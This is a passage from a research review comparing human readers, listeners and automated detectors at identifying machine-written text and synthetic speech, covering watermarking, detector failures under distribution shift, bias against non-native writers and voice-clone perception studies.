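Detectors are sensitive to sampling settings. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) used a small Llama model to write counterparts to 2,000 human texts under each of 37 settings. Binoculars, a free detector that compares two models' word probabilities, had an AUC above 0.99 under some settings and below 0.01 under others. An AUC near 0 means the detector separated the two kinds of text but had them the wrong way round. A classifier trained on a mixture of all the settings was at least 95% accurate on each.

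That study had no human judges, but Dubois and colleagues describe much of the text from the settings that misled Binoculars as nonsensical, so readers would probably have recognized it as machine-generated. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) also finds that detectors not trained on labelled texts do worse when sampling allows more unlikely words, which matches the 2019 pattern for detectors.

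### Human ratings combined with model probabilities

Ippolito and colleagues measured readers and programs separately. Hashimoto and colleagues combined the two in a score called HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation). It approximates the optimal judge using the model's probability for each sentence and the average of 20 crowd workers' ratings of how typical the sentence is. The ratings stand in for the probability that a person would write it.

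Each sentence then becomes a point on a plane, with its typicality on one axis and its log probability per word on the other. To classify a sentence, a program finds the 16 nearest other points and picks the source that most of them share. HUSE is twice the program's error rate, so a score of 0 means the program is always right and 1 means it does no better than guessing. Hashimoto and colleagues also ran the program using only the typicality ratings. Comparing the two scores shows how much the model's probabilities help the program identify the source.

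The experiment varied the generator's temperature and used 100 human and 100 machine sentences for each test. The table gives the scores at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and at 0.7, with accuracy in brackets.

| Task and temperature | Ratings alone | Ratings and model probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries, 1.0 | 0.58 (71%) | 0.53 (74%) |
| News summaries, 0.7 | 0.92 (54%) | 0.26 (87%) |
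| Chat replies, 1.0 | 0.56 (72%) | 0.56 (72%) |
| Chat replies, 0.7 | 0.92 (54%) | 0.49 (76%) |

At a temperature of 1.0, the summarising program wrote enough odd headlines to be identified from human ratings, and its probabilities added little. At 0.7 the odd headlines mostly disappeared because the program kept to a narrow range of safe wordings, and by ratings alone it wrote almost exactly like a journalist. But phrases that it would hardly ever choose, such as "front office", now marked a headline as human. With both the ratings and the probabilities, the classifier's accuracy rose from 74% to 87%, because the output had moved further from human writing even though it looked more human to raters.

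The result for chat replies is weaker, because the combined accuracy rose by only about four points, which could be chance with 200 sentences. The 54% is the accuracy a program could reach from the raters' typicality ratings, and raters who had to name the source themselves might have done better or worse. HUSE is also of little use for a text of unknown origin, because it requires the probabilities of the model that may have written the text.

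### Imitating people on social media

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, changed the instructions and training instead of the sampling rule. They had nine open models write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, imitating particular users. (On Bluesky, each "user" was a group of similar accounts.) Although the title calls it a Turing test, the study used a BERT classifier instead of human judges. For each model, they trained the classifier on that model's replies and an equal number of human ones, then tested it on replies it hadn't seen.

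When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model and platform. The description made little difference, or even made replies slightly easier to detect. Adding examples of the user's earlier replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2–6%, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2–10%. *Fine-tuning*, here meaning further training on users' replies, had widely varying effects, making some models harder to detect and others easier. After a last round of optimisation, the classifier was still right 70–80% of the time.

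Llama 3.1 70B was no harder to detect than versions about a ninth of its size. Models given extra training to follow instructions, as chatbots are, were generally easier to detect than the same companies' models without that training. Pagan and colleagues suggest that this training makes a model's style more regular.

The replies that were harder to detect were also less similar in meaning to what the users had really said. The researchers measured this with a program that represents each reply's meaning as a list of numbers and compares the lists. A score of 1 means the same meaning, and a score near 0 means unrelated meanings. On Bluesky, the median score fell from 0.34 for the version with only a user description to 0.28 for the least detectable version (0.26 according to a figure caption). It fell from 0.18 to 0.16 on X and from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit.

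Pagan and colleagues call human-likeness and accuracy of meaning "competing goals", which seems too strong. Their measure of accuracy compares each reply with the one the user happened to write, but the same user might have made some other point, so a lower score doesn't mean the reply was less sensible. They also compared a model's alternative replies to the same post. The least detectable reply was also the closest in meaning about 5–10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. If the two goals competed, this should have happened less often than chance. They seem instead to be nearly independent.

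In a separate experiment by an overlapping team, *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) tested human judges on similar material. They showed 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions, one real and one written by a model, and asked which was real. The participants were right 61% of the time overall, 66% when the model was GPT-4o and 56% when it was Llama 3 70B. The overall figure corresponds to about 58% accuracy on single items. Pagan and colleagues argue that people judge whether a text is plausible on the surface and miss deeper differences in emotion and structure.

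The two studies used different models and different texts, so 58% and 70–80% can be compared only roughly. People also noticed some of the same cues as the programs. Pagan and colleagues found that "toxicity", a measure of how rude or abusive a text is, and other emotional language set real users apart. Of the 58 people who did best in the Reddit experiment, about half mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humour, and some mentioned excessive politeness. These 58 may not have had any special skill, though. Each person judged about six pairs, and if everyone had the same 61% chance of being right on each pair, around 50 people would have scored that well by luck.

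### Models trained on one author's books

In the sampling experiments, text that looked better to people was often easier for a program to identify. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) found that fine-tuning improved a model's results with both people and detection programs. The researchers asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions and the same 20 sample passages. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

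The 28 writers and 516 graduates from the general public compared pairs of human and machine passages without knowing the source. They chose the better-written passage or the one closer to the author's style. The table shows how often they chose the machine's passage. The figures before fine-tuning are calculated from the paper's odds ratios. The last two rows show how many machine passages each commercial detector flagged.

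| | Instructions and samples | Fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer in style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |
| Flagged by Pangram | 97% | 3% |
| Flagged by GPTZero | 91% | 0% |

The readers judged quality and style, not source, but their choices give some indirect evidence about source. Before fine-tuning, the trained writers tended to reject the passages that Pangram scored as most machine-like, and the number of clichés explained about 16% of this tendency. After fine-tuning, the tendency largely disappeared, and clichés explained only about 1% of it. The writers and the detector had evidently been reacting to some of the same habits, which fine-tuning removed. Chakrabarty and colleagues also mention a New Yorker report that accomplished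 novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned imitations from human writing.

The 3% detection rate comes from only 30 passages, one from each fine-tuned model. Pangram flagged one of them, so its true detection rate for such text could be as high as 17%. The two columns also cover different sets of authors, and two of the three models in the first column are not in the second. But these differences could hardly explain a fall from 97% to 3%.

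Fine-tuning had a much less consistent effect on the social media replies, probably in part because the two studies used different kinds of detector. Pagan and colleagues trained a new classifier on each model's output, so it could learn whatever traces fine-tuning left behind. Pangram and GPTZero were ready-made and had probably seen little text from models like these. Their failure shows that fine-tuning removed the clues they relied on, but the passages may have contained others. Nobody in the study trained a detector on passages from the fine-tuned models to find out. The models and text lengths also differed, so the detectors may not be the whole explanation.

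### Watermarks

A watermark is designed to help a program identify machine text without changing what readers notice. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. Like Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme, SynthID-Text uses a secret key to favour certain words, but it chooses them through a kind of tournament.

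Before choosing each token, the software combines the key with the last four tokens and uses the result to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin. It then draws candidates according to the model's probabilities and matches them in pairs. The candidate with the higher score wins, and the software breaks ties at random. The winners meet in further rounds, with new scores each time, until one is left. Dathathri and colleagues usually ran 30 rounds.

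To see why a reader notices nothing, take a single round in which the model gives "big" a probability of 60% and "large" 40%. Half the time the two words have the same score, and "big" wins 60% of the time as usual. A quarter of the time only "big" scores 1. It then loses only if both candidates are "large", which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 or 16%, so it wins 84% of the time. In the remaining quarter only "large" scores 1, and "big" wins only if both candidates are "big", which happens 36% of the time. On average, "big" wins

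½ × 60% + ¼ × 84% + ¼ × 36% = 60%

of the time, exactly as it would without the watermark. Someone without the key therefore sees each word as often as before. But someone with the key can work out the scores, and the winning word has a score of 1 in 62% of cases instead of 50%. Over 200 such choices, that makes about 124 instead of 100, give or take seven. The detector does this calculation for all the rounds and doesn't need the language model at all.

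The signal depends on the model having a real choice between words. If "big" had a probability of 99%, the winning word would score 1 only 50.5% of the time, and the detector would need nearly 600 times as many words to get equally strong evidence. Computer code and short factual answers often leave the model little choice, which weakens their watermarks. Dathathri and colleagues also describe a version with more than two candidates in each match, which gives a stronger signal but changes how often words appear.

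Google compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers in an experiment with nearly 20 million Gemini responses. It measured quality by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). Users liked the watermarked answers about as much, with no significant difference in ratings. They weren't trying to spot a watermark, so the evidence that they couldn't have done so comes mainly from the mathematics, which applies only to single responses. With one fixed key, repeated answers to the same question become more alike, and someone who collected many of them might notice.

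In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) later tested the public version of SynthID-Text independently on two open models. They found that it changed the quality of prose no more than a different random seed did. On code, it lowered one model's correctness by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's, but the detector did little better than guessing.

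*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) also reports poor results for the SynthID detector, which found the mark in only 20% of marked texts and returned "uncertain" for the rest. After the researchers reworded the texts without changing their meaning, it lost 58 of its 59 detections. It also flagged 5.4% of human texts, including a standard sentence for typing practice. Having the key therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable verdict, especially on code or altered texts.

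These tests may not reflect how well the watermarks in commercial chatbots work, because companies can choose their own settings. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark machine-generated content, and Anthropic has announced that all Claude models released after 2 August carry a watermark based on SynthID-Text. Some users complained that the watermark would make answers worse, particularly code. Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can check this complaint, because Anthropic hasn't released matching answers with and without the watermark.

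Correctly detecting a watermark doesn't establish who wrote a text. Anthropic acknowledges that text written by a person and edited by Claude also carries the mark.

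## How well text detectors hold up outside their training data

Most detectors, apart from those that look for a watermark planted by the company, learn to distinguish human from machine writing from examples. They often classify more than 99% of new texts from the same collection as those examples correctly, but do much worse on other material. The usual reason is *distribution shift*, a change in the human or machine writing since the detector was trained.

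Suppose that in a training collection, every machine text restates the question and avoids contractions, and no human text does either. A detector could check for either feature alone and classify every training text correctly. If a new model stops restating the question but still avoids contractions, a detector that checks for restated questions will miss all its texts, while one that checks for contractions will still catch them. Nothing in the training collection shows which rule to prefer. Ren and colleagues state the general result that if a classifier is flexible enough, many rules fit the training data perfectly, but only some of them also fit later data. The detector's failure comes from the rule it learned, since the new texts may be as different from human writing as the old ones were.

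Sometimes a detector does worse on new data only because its threshold is wrong. Baidya and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, on human and ChatGPT answers to questions. It correctly classified about 97% of new answers from that collection, but only 80% from a second collection, in which the open model Mistral 7B wrote the machine answers. Its AUC on the second collection was still 0.97 because it ranked most machine answers above most human ones, but many human answers now scored above the threshold. Nearly all its errors were false alarms, so it wrongly flagged about 40% of the human answers.

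### New models and changing human writing

Ren and colleagues trained small classifiers on scientific abstracts to recognise single sentences written by one language model, then tested them on sentences by another. A classifier trained on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B detected only 55% of the sentences by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Classifiers tested on sentences by the same model they were trained on almost always detected more than 89%.

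Pangram was trained on a far larger collection, millions of texts of dozens of kinds, but it had the same problem. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Pangram judged 66% of the model's abstracts fully human, though it was nearly perfect on older models. Pangram had reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text at the time. Ren and colleagues can't explain the conflict, but they suggest that the abstracts they tested may have been too short or too unlike Pangram's training material. If so, a detector's success with a new model on one kind of writing is weak evidence that it will succeed on other kinds. An update in May largely fixed the problem with GPT-5.4. Deliberately rewriting another model's abstracts had an even larger effect, cutting Pangram's detection rate from 96% to 27%.

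Human writing changes more slowly than machine text, but new samples of it are harder to collect. Anyone can generate fresh machine text, whereas almost any text published since 2022 might be partly machine-made, so detectors rely on ageing examples of human writing. To test the effect, Ren and colleagues pretended that language models had become common after 2010. They trained a classifier on abstracts from 2010 and tested it on later ones. It wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from 2010 and 27% of those from 2020. A widely used method for estimating the machine-written share of a collection gave 2.3% of sentences for 2010 and 15.1% for 2020, when the true share was practically zero.

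In these experiments, new models mostly caused detectors to miss machine text, while changes in human writing caused false alarms. These false alarms could make studies overestimate how fast AI writing is spreading. Classifiers trained on abstracts from 2020 estimated more than three times as much growth by 2025 as a method designed to adapt to changes in human writing. Pangram's estimate was close to the adaptive method's, so a large commercial training collection may give some protection against this error, at least so far.

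### Learning from unlabelled batches

Ren and colleagues propose the adaptive method as a remedy. Suppose a journal receives a thousand abstracts, an unknown number of them written by a new model, and also has a stock of old abstracts that people certainly wrote. The method trains a classifier to pass all the old abstracts and flag as many of the new ones as it can. New abstracts by people resemble the old ones, so the classifier can't flag them without also flagging some of the old ones, but it is free to flag the machine-written abstracts. Nobody has to label these, because patterns typical of the new model recur across the batch, as "sincerely apologize" did in the students' emails.

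The method caught 93% of the rewritten text, compared with 27% for Pangram. The researchers then ran more rounds, each with new rewriting aimed at the latest detector. By the last round, the method caught 99% of machine sentences and an ordinary classifier caught 49%. The reported accuracy implies that both wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences. That error rate may be tolerable for estimating how much of a collection is machine text, if the estimate corrects for it, but not for accusing someone over a single sentence.

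The remedy needs a batch with enough machine text of a similar kind, which a teacher with one doubtful essay doesn't have. It also assumes that people still write as they did in the old examples. When that isn't true, Ren and colleagues start from known machine text instead. With this version, the false positive rate stayed near 10% from 2010 to 2020, but the classifier became worse at catching machine text. If the models are unfamiliar and people's writing has also changed, neither version's guarantee applies.

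### Clues from how a collection was made

A rule can also fit the training data without having anything to do with writing. Voznyuk and Grabovoy's formula uses 27 superficial features, such as sentence length and punctuation, but not which words a text contains. It still had *macro-F1* scores between 0.83 and 0.997 on their ten scientific collections. (Macro-F1 is usually close to accuracy when half the texts come from each source.) On three collections of abstracts, much of this success came from line breaks and spaces. The human abstracts had kept the narrow lines of their source files, about 76 characters wide, while most of the machine abstracts were unbroken blocks. In one collection, calling every text with a double space human was right 99% of the time.

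RoBERTa classifiers trained on these three collections scored at least 0.995 on new texts from the same collection. On four collections without the same formatting difference, they scored 0.333, the score a program gets by always giving the same answer. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy removed the formatting before training, the average on those four collections rose to 0.65. That is still poor, so the classifiers must have learned other clues that also didn't carry over.

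The researchers also checked whether existing detectors relied on layout, by re-wrapping the lines of machine-written abstracts without changing a word. One public detector, trained on early ChatGPT answers, reversed 42–58% of its correct "machine" verdicts, not counting reversals that any layout change would cause. (The paper's abstract gives 20–27%, but according to the body, those figures are the average drop in the detector's score on a scale from 0 to 1.) The detector had caught fewer than half of these abstracts before the re-wrapping. Another public detector, RADAR, was unaffected. Giving human abstracts the machine layout changed at most 2% of verdicts, so this weakness leads to missed machine text more than to false accusations. They tested only older public detectors this way, so it is unclear whether Pangram or GPTZero shares this weakness.

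A score of 99% on one of these three collections is therefore hardly evidence that a detector recognises machine writing. But the artefact doesn't explain every near-perfect result. On three other collections, formatting barely helped, yet a classifier that counted words scored at least 0.99. The human and machine texts there differed in style, though perhaps only in one model's style in one field. To find out how far a high score carries over to other text, researchers have to test the detector on a collection that someone else built differently.

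The Russian study *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* found an even simpler shortcut in its own data. The source of each document was enough by itself to separate the human and machine texts perfectly in most tests. When the study changed the wording of the writing task but kept the topic and model the same, three scoring methods rated the texts as less machine-like, while a model judge rated them as more machine-like. All of these texts were machine-generated, so the methods were evidently measuring different things.

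### Commercial and free detectors on the same texts

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) gives the most detailed error rates for commercial detectors. Jabarian and Imas took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres, and had four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, write matching passages. The table shows the share of human passages each detector wrongly flagged, then the share of machine passages it missed, averaged over the four models. The free RoBERTa classifier dates from the time of GPT-2.

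| Detector | Novels, about 970 words | News, about 460 words | Amazon reviews, about 80 words | Amazon reviews under 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0.2% | 0.5% / 0.4% | 1.9% / 0.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.3% / 0.2% | 0.3% / 0.4% | 1.7% / 1.0% | – |
| GPTZero | 0.5% / 1.0% | 1.0% / 0.8% | 2.4% / 3.3% | 3.0% / 8.2% |
| RoBERTa | 53% / 12% | 78% / 10% | 31% / 34% | 29% / 34% |

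All three commercial detectors did worse on short texts, and OriginalityAI returned no score for some of the shortest. But these figures are the best each detector could do, because Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that worked best for each genre on the same passages they used for testing. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, which an ordinary user would have no way of knowing.

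With a fixed threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1–3% of each model's texts. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed at most 3% of each model's texts. OriginalityAI flagged only 0.1% of the human passages but missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's. Most of those misses were due to the threshold, since OriginalityAI ranked Claude Opus 4's passages almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.98 in every genre. RoBERTa flagged 95% of the human passages. After a commercial service rewrote the machine texts, Pangram still missed no more than 5% in any genre, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. Pangram performed much better against this service than against the rewriting that Ren and colleagues targeted at it.

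The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on human writing and on text from newer models. The human writing consisted of 495 passages of about 500 words each by well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of these passages as machine-generated, while OriginalityAI flagged 19, including 16 of fiction. When Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a simple instruction, no detector missed more than two of 297 passages. When the models imitated a particular author, the detectors missed 10–18% of passages overall and 24–29% of the scientific writing. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's scientific imitations but only one of the 99 pieces of fiction. The fiction result fits Chakrabarty and colleagues' finding that Pangram caught nearly all literary imitations by models without fine-tuning.

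Free detectors can perform far worse on text from current models. In *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 of them on text by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.74, and their ranking depended on the kind of text. The best detector on scientific abstracts had an AUC of 0.88 on those but 0.51, close to guessing, on restaurant and shop reviews. A general claim that detectors work or don't work therefore means little unless it specifies which detectors and which texts.

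A detector's measured accuracy also depends on what counts as machine text. GPTZero and Pangram sometimes label a document "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran both on essays from before ChatGPT and found that they rarely labelled one "AI". Counting "mixed" verdicts as detections raised the false positive rate considerably, and for GPTZero, also counting less confident verdicts raised it about tenfold. Many people now write with a model's help, which most training collections don't reflect. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) recorded every edit as 99 people wrote texts, most of them together with language models. On these texts, detectors often did well under one definition of "AI-generated" and poorly under another.

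### People writing in a second language

In 2023 Liang and colleagues reported that seven detectors often flagged English essays by Chinese students as machine-written, but rarely flagged essays by native speakers. They attributed this to lower perplexity, because people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences. The study is still widely cited, sometimes wrongly. At least one of the seven detectors flagged about 98% of the Chinese students' essays, but *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) attributes that figure to a single detector. The detector company Turnitin replied to the study that it had found a significant difference only for texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

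Two groups of writers being compared may also differ in topic or education. To avoid this problem, *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers with the same manuscripts after professional editing by native speakers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, 13 public detectors had false positive rates from 0% to 100%. The four simplest methods, based on word probabilities, flagged almost everything, so their thresholds were useless for this material. Binoculars flagged almost nothing.

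Clumsy English doesn't fully explain the false alarms, because editing the manuscripts didn't consistently reduce them. One classifier's false alarm rate fell from 17% to 8% after editing, but the rate for Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker version of DetectGPT, rose from 25% to 32%. The more heavily a manuscript was edited, the more its score tended to change. These detectors therefore respond to style even when the author and content stay the same, though for six of the 13, the changes were too small to matter in practice. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. The study had no native speakers' manuscripts for comparison, so it can't show how much more often non-native speakers face false alarms, and it didn't test Pangram or GPTZero.

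The bias against non-native writers may not exist in every language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the opposite of the English result. A detector that treats predictable text as machine-made would then favour the non-native writers.

### Detectors in other languages

English-trained detectors can fail completely in another language. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, collected 3,811 Kazakh passages from before ChatGPT and had nine models write or alter other passages. One public detector flagged 81% of the human test passages and tended to score them as more machine-like than the machine text. Another flagged 80% of student reports and essays. When Ozaman reset the thresholds to allow about 1% false alarms, none of the five public detectors caught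 more than 1.3% of the machine text. In a later check, only 33 of 52 sampled human passages were free of defects such as missing text, but the worst detector still flagged 28 of those 33.

Training on Kazakh helped a great deal, and a classifier trained on the collection had an AUC of 0.998. But at its default threshold it still flagged 8% of human passages as machine-generated, and 24% when Ozaman cut them to 50 words. The machine texts in the training data were shorter than the human ones, so the classifier had probably learned to treat shortness as a sign of machine generation. With a stricter threshold, it caught only 47% of the passages by KazLLM, a model built in Kazakhstan whose output wasn't in the training data. Pangram and GPTZero don't list Kazakh among their supported languages.

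### Which failures people share

Human readers, like detectors, can become less reliable when new models appear. One of the five expert readers, a copyeditor, failed to recognize a new model's text, much as Pangram failed to recognize GPT-5.4's. The other four experts adapted without needing anything like Pangram's update.

Like detectors, people may mistake an unusual human style for a machine's. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* mentions anecdotal evidence that both readers and detectors do this to autistic writers. Respondents to the Japanese survey took unnatural phrasing as a sign of a machine, which would count against anyone writing in a second language. But none of these studies measured how often readers wrongly flag such writers, so we can't tell whether readers or detectors make this mistake more often.

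Short texts are a clearer problem for detectors than for people, who did better on social media comments than on news in Chein and colleagues' study. Other failures are almost entirely limited to programs. Readers, for example, are unlikely to judge who wrote an abstract by its double spaces. Disguising o1-pro's articles hurt GPTZero but not the expert readers' majority vote. People could also judge Kazakh texts, unlike the English-trained detectors. In an earlier study that Ozaman cites, people were right about 80% of the time on pairs of GPT-4o and Wikipedia texts.

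A detector's mistakes are also more consistent than people's. The urologists agreed with each other only as often as chance would predict, so if one wrongly suspected an author, another might well not have. A detector that wrongly flags an essay because of its author's style will probably flag that person's next essay too, and a second teacher who runs the same program will get the same wrong answer.

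## Speech: listeners and detectors

A five-second recording at 16,000 samples per second contains 80,000 numbers, while its transcript has perhaps fifteen words. Synthetic speech can therefore carry many traces of its origin that no listener would notice. Researchers have asked listeners whether a voice sounds natural, whether it belongs to a real person, and whether it belongs to one particular person. The answers can differ for the same clip, and most detectors test only whether the voice is real.

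### How machines produce speech

Many synthesisers work in two stages. One model turns the text into a *spectrogram*, a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency and moment. A *vocoder* then turns the spectrogram into an audio waveform. The spectrogram normally leaves out phase, the point that each frequency has reached in its cycle, so the vocoder has to estimate it. People are not very sensitive to phase, but a program can measure the small breaks that this estimate leaves. It can also measure slight distortions of the *formants*, the resonances of the throat and mouth that distinguish one vowel from another. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) names both as clues that detectors learn. Other detectors analyse more complex features of speech, according to the review *Deepfake Media Forensics*.

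Newer systems leave different traces. Microsoft's VALL-E uses a *neural codec*, a compression program built from neural networks, to turn speech into a sequence of tokens. A language model then predicts new tokens, much as a chatbot does, and the codec turns them back into sound. Diffusion models start from noise and refine it in many small steps. Voice-conversion programs make a recording of one person sound like another. A detector that has learned to recognize one vocoder's traces may miss those of all these systems. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* found that a detector's performance fell sharply on eight newer systems.

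### Equal error rate

Speech researchers usually score a detector by its *equal error rate* (EER), its error rate at the threshold where its false-alarm and miss rates are equal. A detector with an EER of 4% wrongly flags 4% of real recordings and misses 4% of synthetic ones at that threshold. Guessing gives an EER of 50%. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a sensitivity (d′) of 1 corresponds to an EER of about 31%, and a d′ of about 3.3 corresponds to an EER of 5%.

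Researchers find this threshold using the correct answers, which a bank or newsroom doesn't have. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested a widely used detector on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake clips of celebrities and politicians. The detector's EER was 0.21% on data like its training material and rose to 11.2% on In-the-Wild. But at the threshold that had worked on the original data, it flagged 78.7% of the real recordings as synthetic, while missing only 0.3% of the fakes.

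Rescaling the scores can't improve the equal error rate, because it leaves the clips in the same order, but it can make a fixed threshold work better. One correction treated the top quarter of scores as real speech and the bottom quarter as fake, and reduced the false-alarm rate on In-the-Wild to 47.3%. On another collection, where 96% of the clips were fake, the same correction made the detector accept every clip. The correction is therefore unreliable when the user doesn't know how common fakes are.

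### What "human parity" means

Developers claim "human parity" or "human-level quality" when listeners rate synthetic speech as highly as recordings of people. In *NaturalSpeech* (2022), twenty judges rated each of 50 sentences for quality. The average, called a *mean opinion score*, was 4.56 for the system and 4.58 for the recordings. When judges compared the two directly, their average preference was −0.01, where zero means no preference. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the system met the paper's definition of human-level quality.

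Such ratings, like readers' preferences between texts, don't show whether anyone can identify the source. Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021), in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*, point out that listeners in these tests usually know they are hearing a machine, and that a clip can sound very natural and still be recognisable as synthetic. A detector needs only a consistent difference between human and synthetic speech, and a difference in phase might not affect anyone's rating.

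Detectors have done well on several systems from the same families. The title of *VALL-E 2* (2024) includes the words "human parity". *CodecFake* (2024) tested detectors on speech from VALL-E, the predecessor of VALL-E 2. Detectors trained on speech that had passed through a neural codec had EERs of 0.4% and 0.53%, while those trained on older synthetic speech did poorly. *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?* (2024) tested detectors on nine generators, including VALL-E and NaturalSpeech 3, a later system in the NaturalSpeech series. The best detector averaged 90% accuracy, but only 60% on ByteDance's Seed-TTS and 78% on speech from OpenAI. If the average weights each generator equally, accuracy on the other seven was about 96%.

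*RVCBench* (2026), a test of voice cloning, reports EERs of 4%, 15% and 27% for three detectors on a system it abbreviates to "Style." This appears to be StyleTTS 2, whose developers also described their work as a step towards human-level speech. Speech that listeners rate highly may therefore be easy or hard to detect, depending on the detector.

Natural-sounding speech can still be recognizable as synthetic, but even specialists sometimes treat naturalness as proof that people can't tell the difference. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) states that listeners can no longer distinguish the best synthetic speech from recordings, and cites a 2018 paper on Google's Tacotron 2. But in a listening test reported in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), people caught 75% of clips from the family of systems that includes Tacotron 2. They also wrongly flagged 36%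 of real recordings, so they were far from reliable, but clearly better than chance.

### Whether the voice is real

In *Warning* (2023), Mai, Bray and colleagues played English and Mandarin speech clips to 529 people, who identified 73% of the synthetic ones. Language made no difference, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. The experiment used one speaker per language and synthesisers that are now old.

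Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that copies a voice from a short sample. They asked 300 listeners whether single clips, averaging about five seconds, were real or AI-generated. Listeners correctly identified 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones, a d′ of about 0.7. They did better on longer clips and on spontaneous speech. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for clips of someone reading aloud and 77% for clips of someone answering a question freely.

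Many listeners said they paid attention to inflection, breathing or background noise. All of them correctly judged the same six real clips, which contained mouth clicks, "um"s and audible noise. But across the whole collection, background noise had no significant effect on accuracy, and the researchers advise people to ignore it on the phone.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that clones could be much harder to recognise as artificial. They also used ElevenLabs, and compared 40 human voices with their clones and with 40 "generic" AI voices that copied no particular person. Each of the three experiments had 50 listeners. The table shows how often listeners called each kind of voice human.

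| Kind of voice | Test with generic AI voices | Test with clones | Test with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 81% | 62% | 72% |
| Clone | – | 58% | 70% |
| Generic AI | 41% | – | 39% |

Listeners had a d′ of 1.30 for the generic voices in the first test but only 0.10 for the clones in the second, not significantly better than guessing. In the third test, d′ for the clones was 0.13. (The paper gives 2.93 for the generic voices in that test, but the percentages in the table imply about 0.9.)

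Both teams used the same cloning service, so the preparation of the clips probably explains much of the difference between a d′ of 0.7 and one of 0.1. Lavan and colleagues used single read sentences, removed breaths and noise from all the recordings, and regenerated any clip with an obvious fault. They wanted to test carefully made clips, like those a fraudster might produce. But cleaning the human recordings also removed the clicks and hesitations that may have helped Barrington and colleagues' listeners.

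The table also shows that listeners judge real voices differently depending on what else they hear. The human recordings were identical in all three tests, but listeners called them human 81% of the time among generic voices and 62% among clones.

A voice can seem trustworthy without sounding real. Before listeners in Lavan and colleagues' study learned that any voices were artificial, they rated the generic voices as slightly more trustworthy than the human ones, 57.9 against 53.8 out of 100. They later rated the same generic voices as much less real than the human ones, 44.7 against 64.0. Clones and humans had almost the same average score for realness, 56.6 and 57.6, although some individual clones sounded more real than people.

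### Whether it is the right person

Someone who gets a call from a relative asking for money may never wonder whether the voice is synthetic, because they recognise it or think they do. Barrington and colleagues therefore played pairs of clips to another 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning AI. The median listener answered "same" for 100% of pairs of real recordings of one speaker, 83% of pairs with a speaker and that speaker's clone, and 11% of pairs with two similar-sounding people. The clones preserved most, but not all, of what listeners use to recognise a voice.

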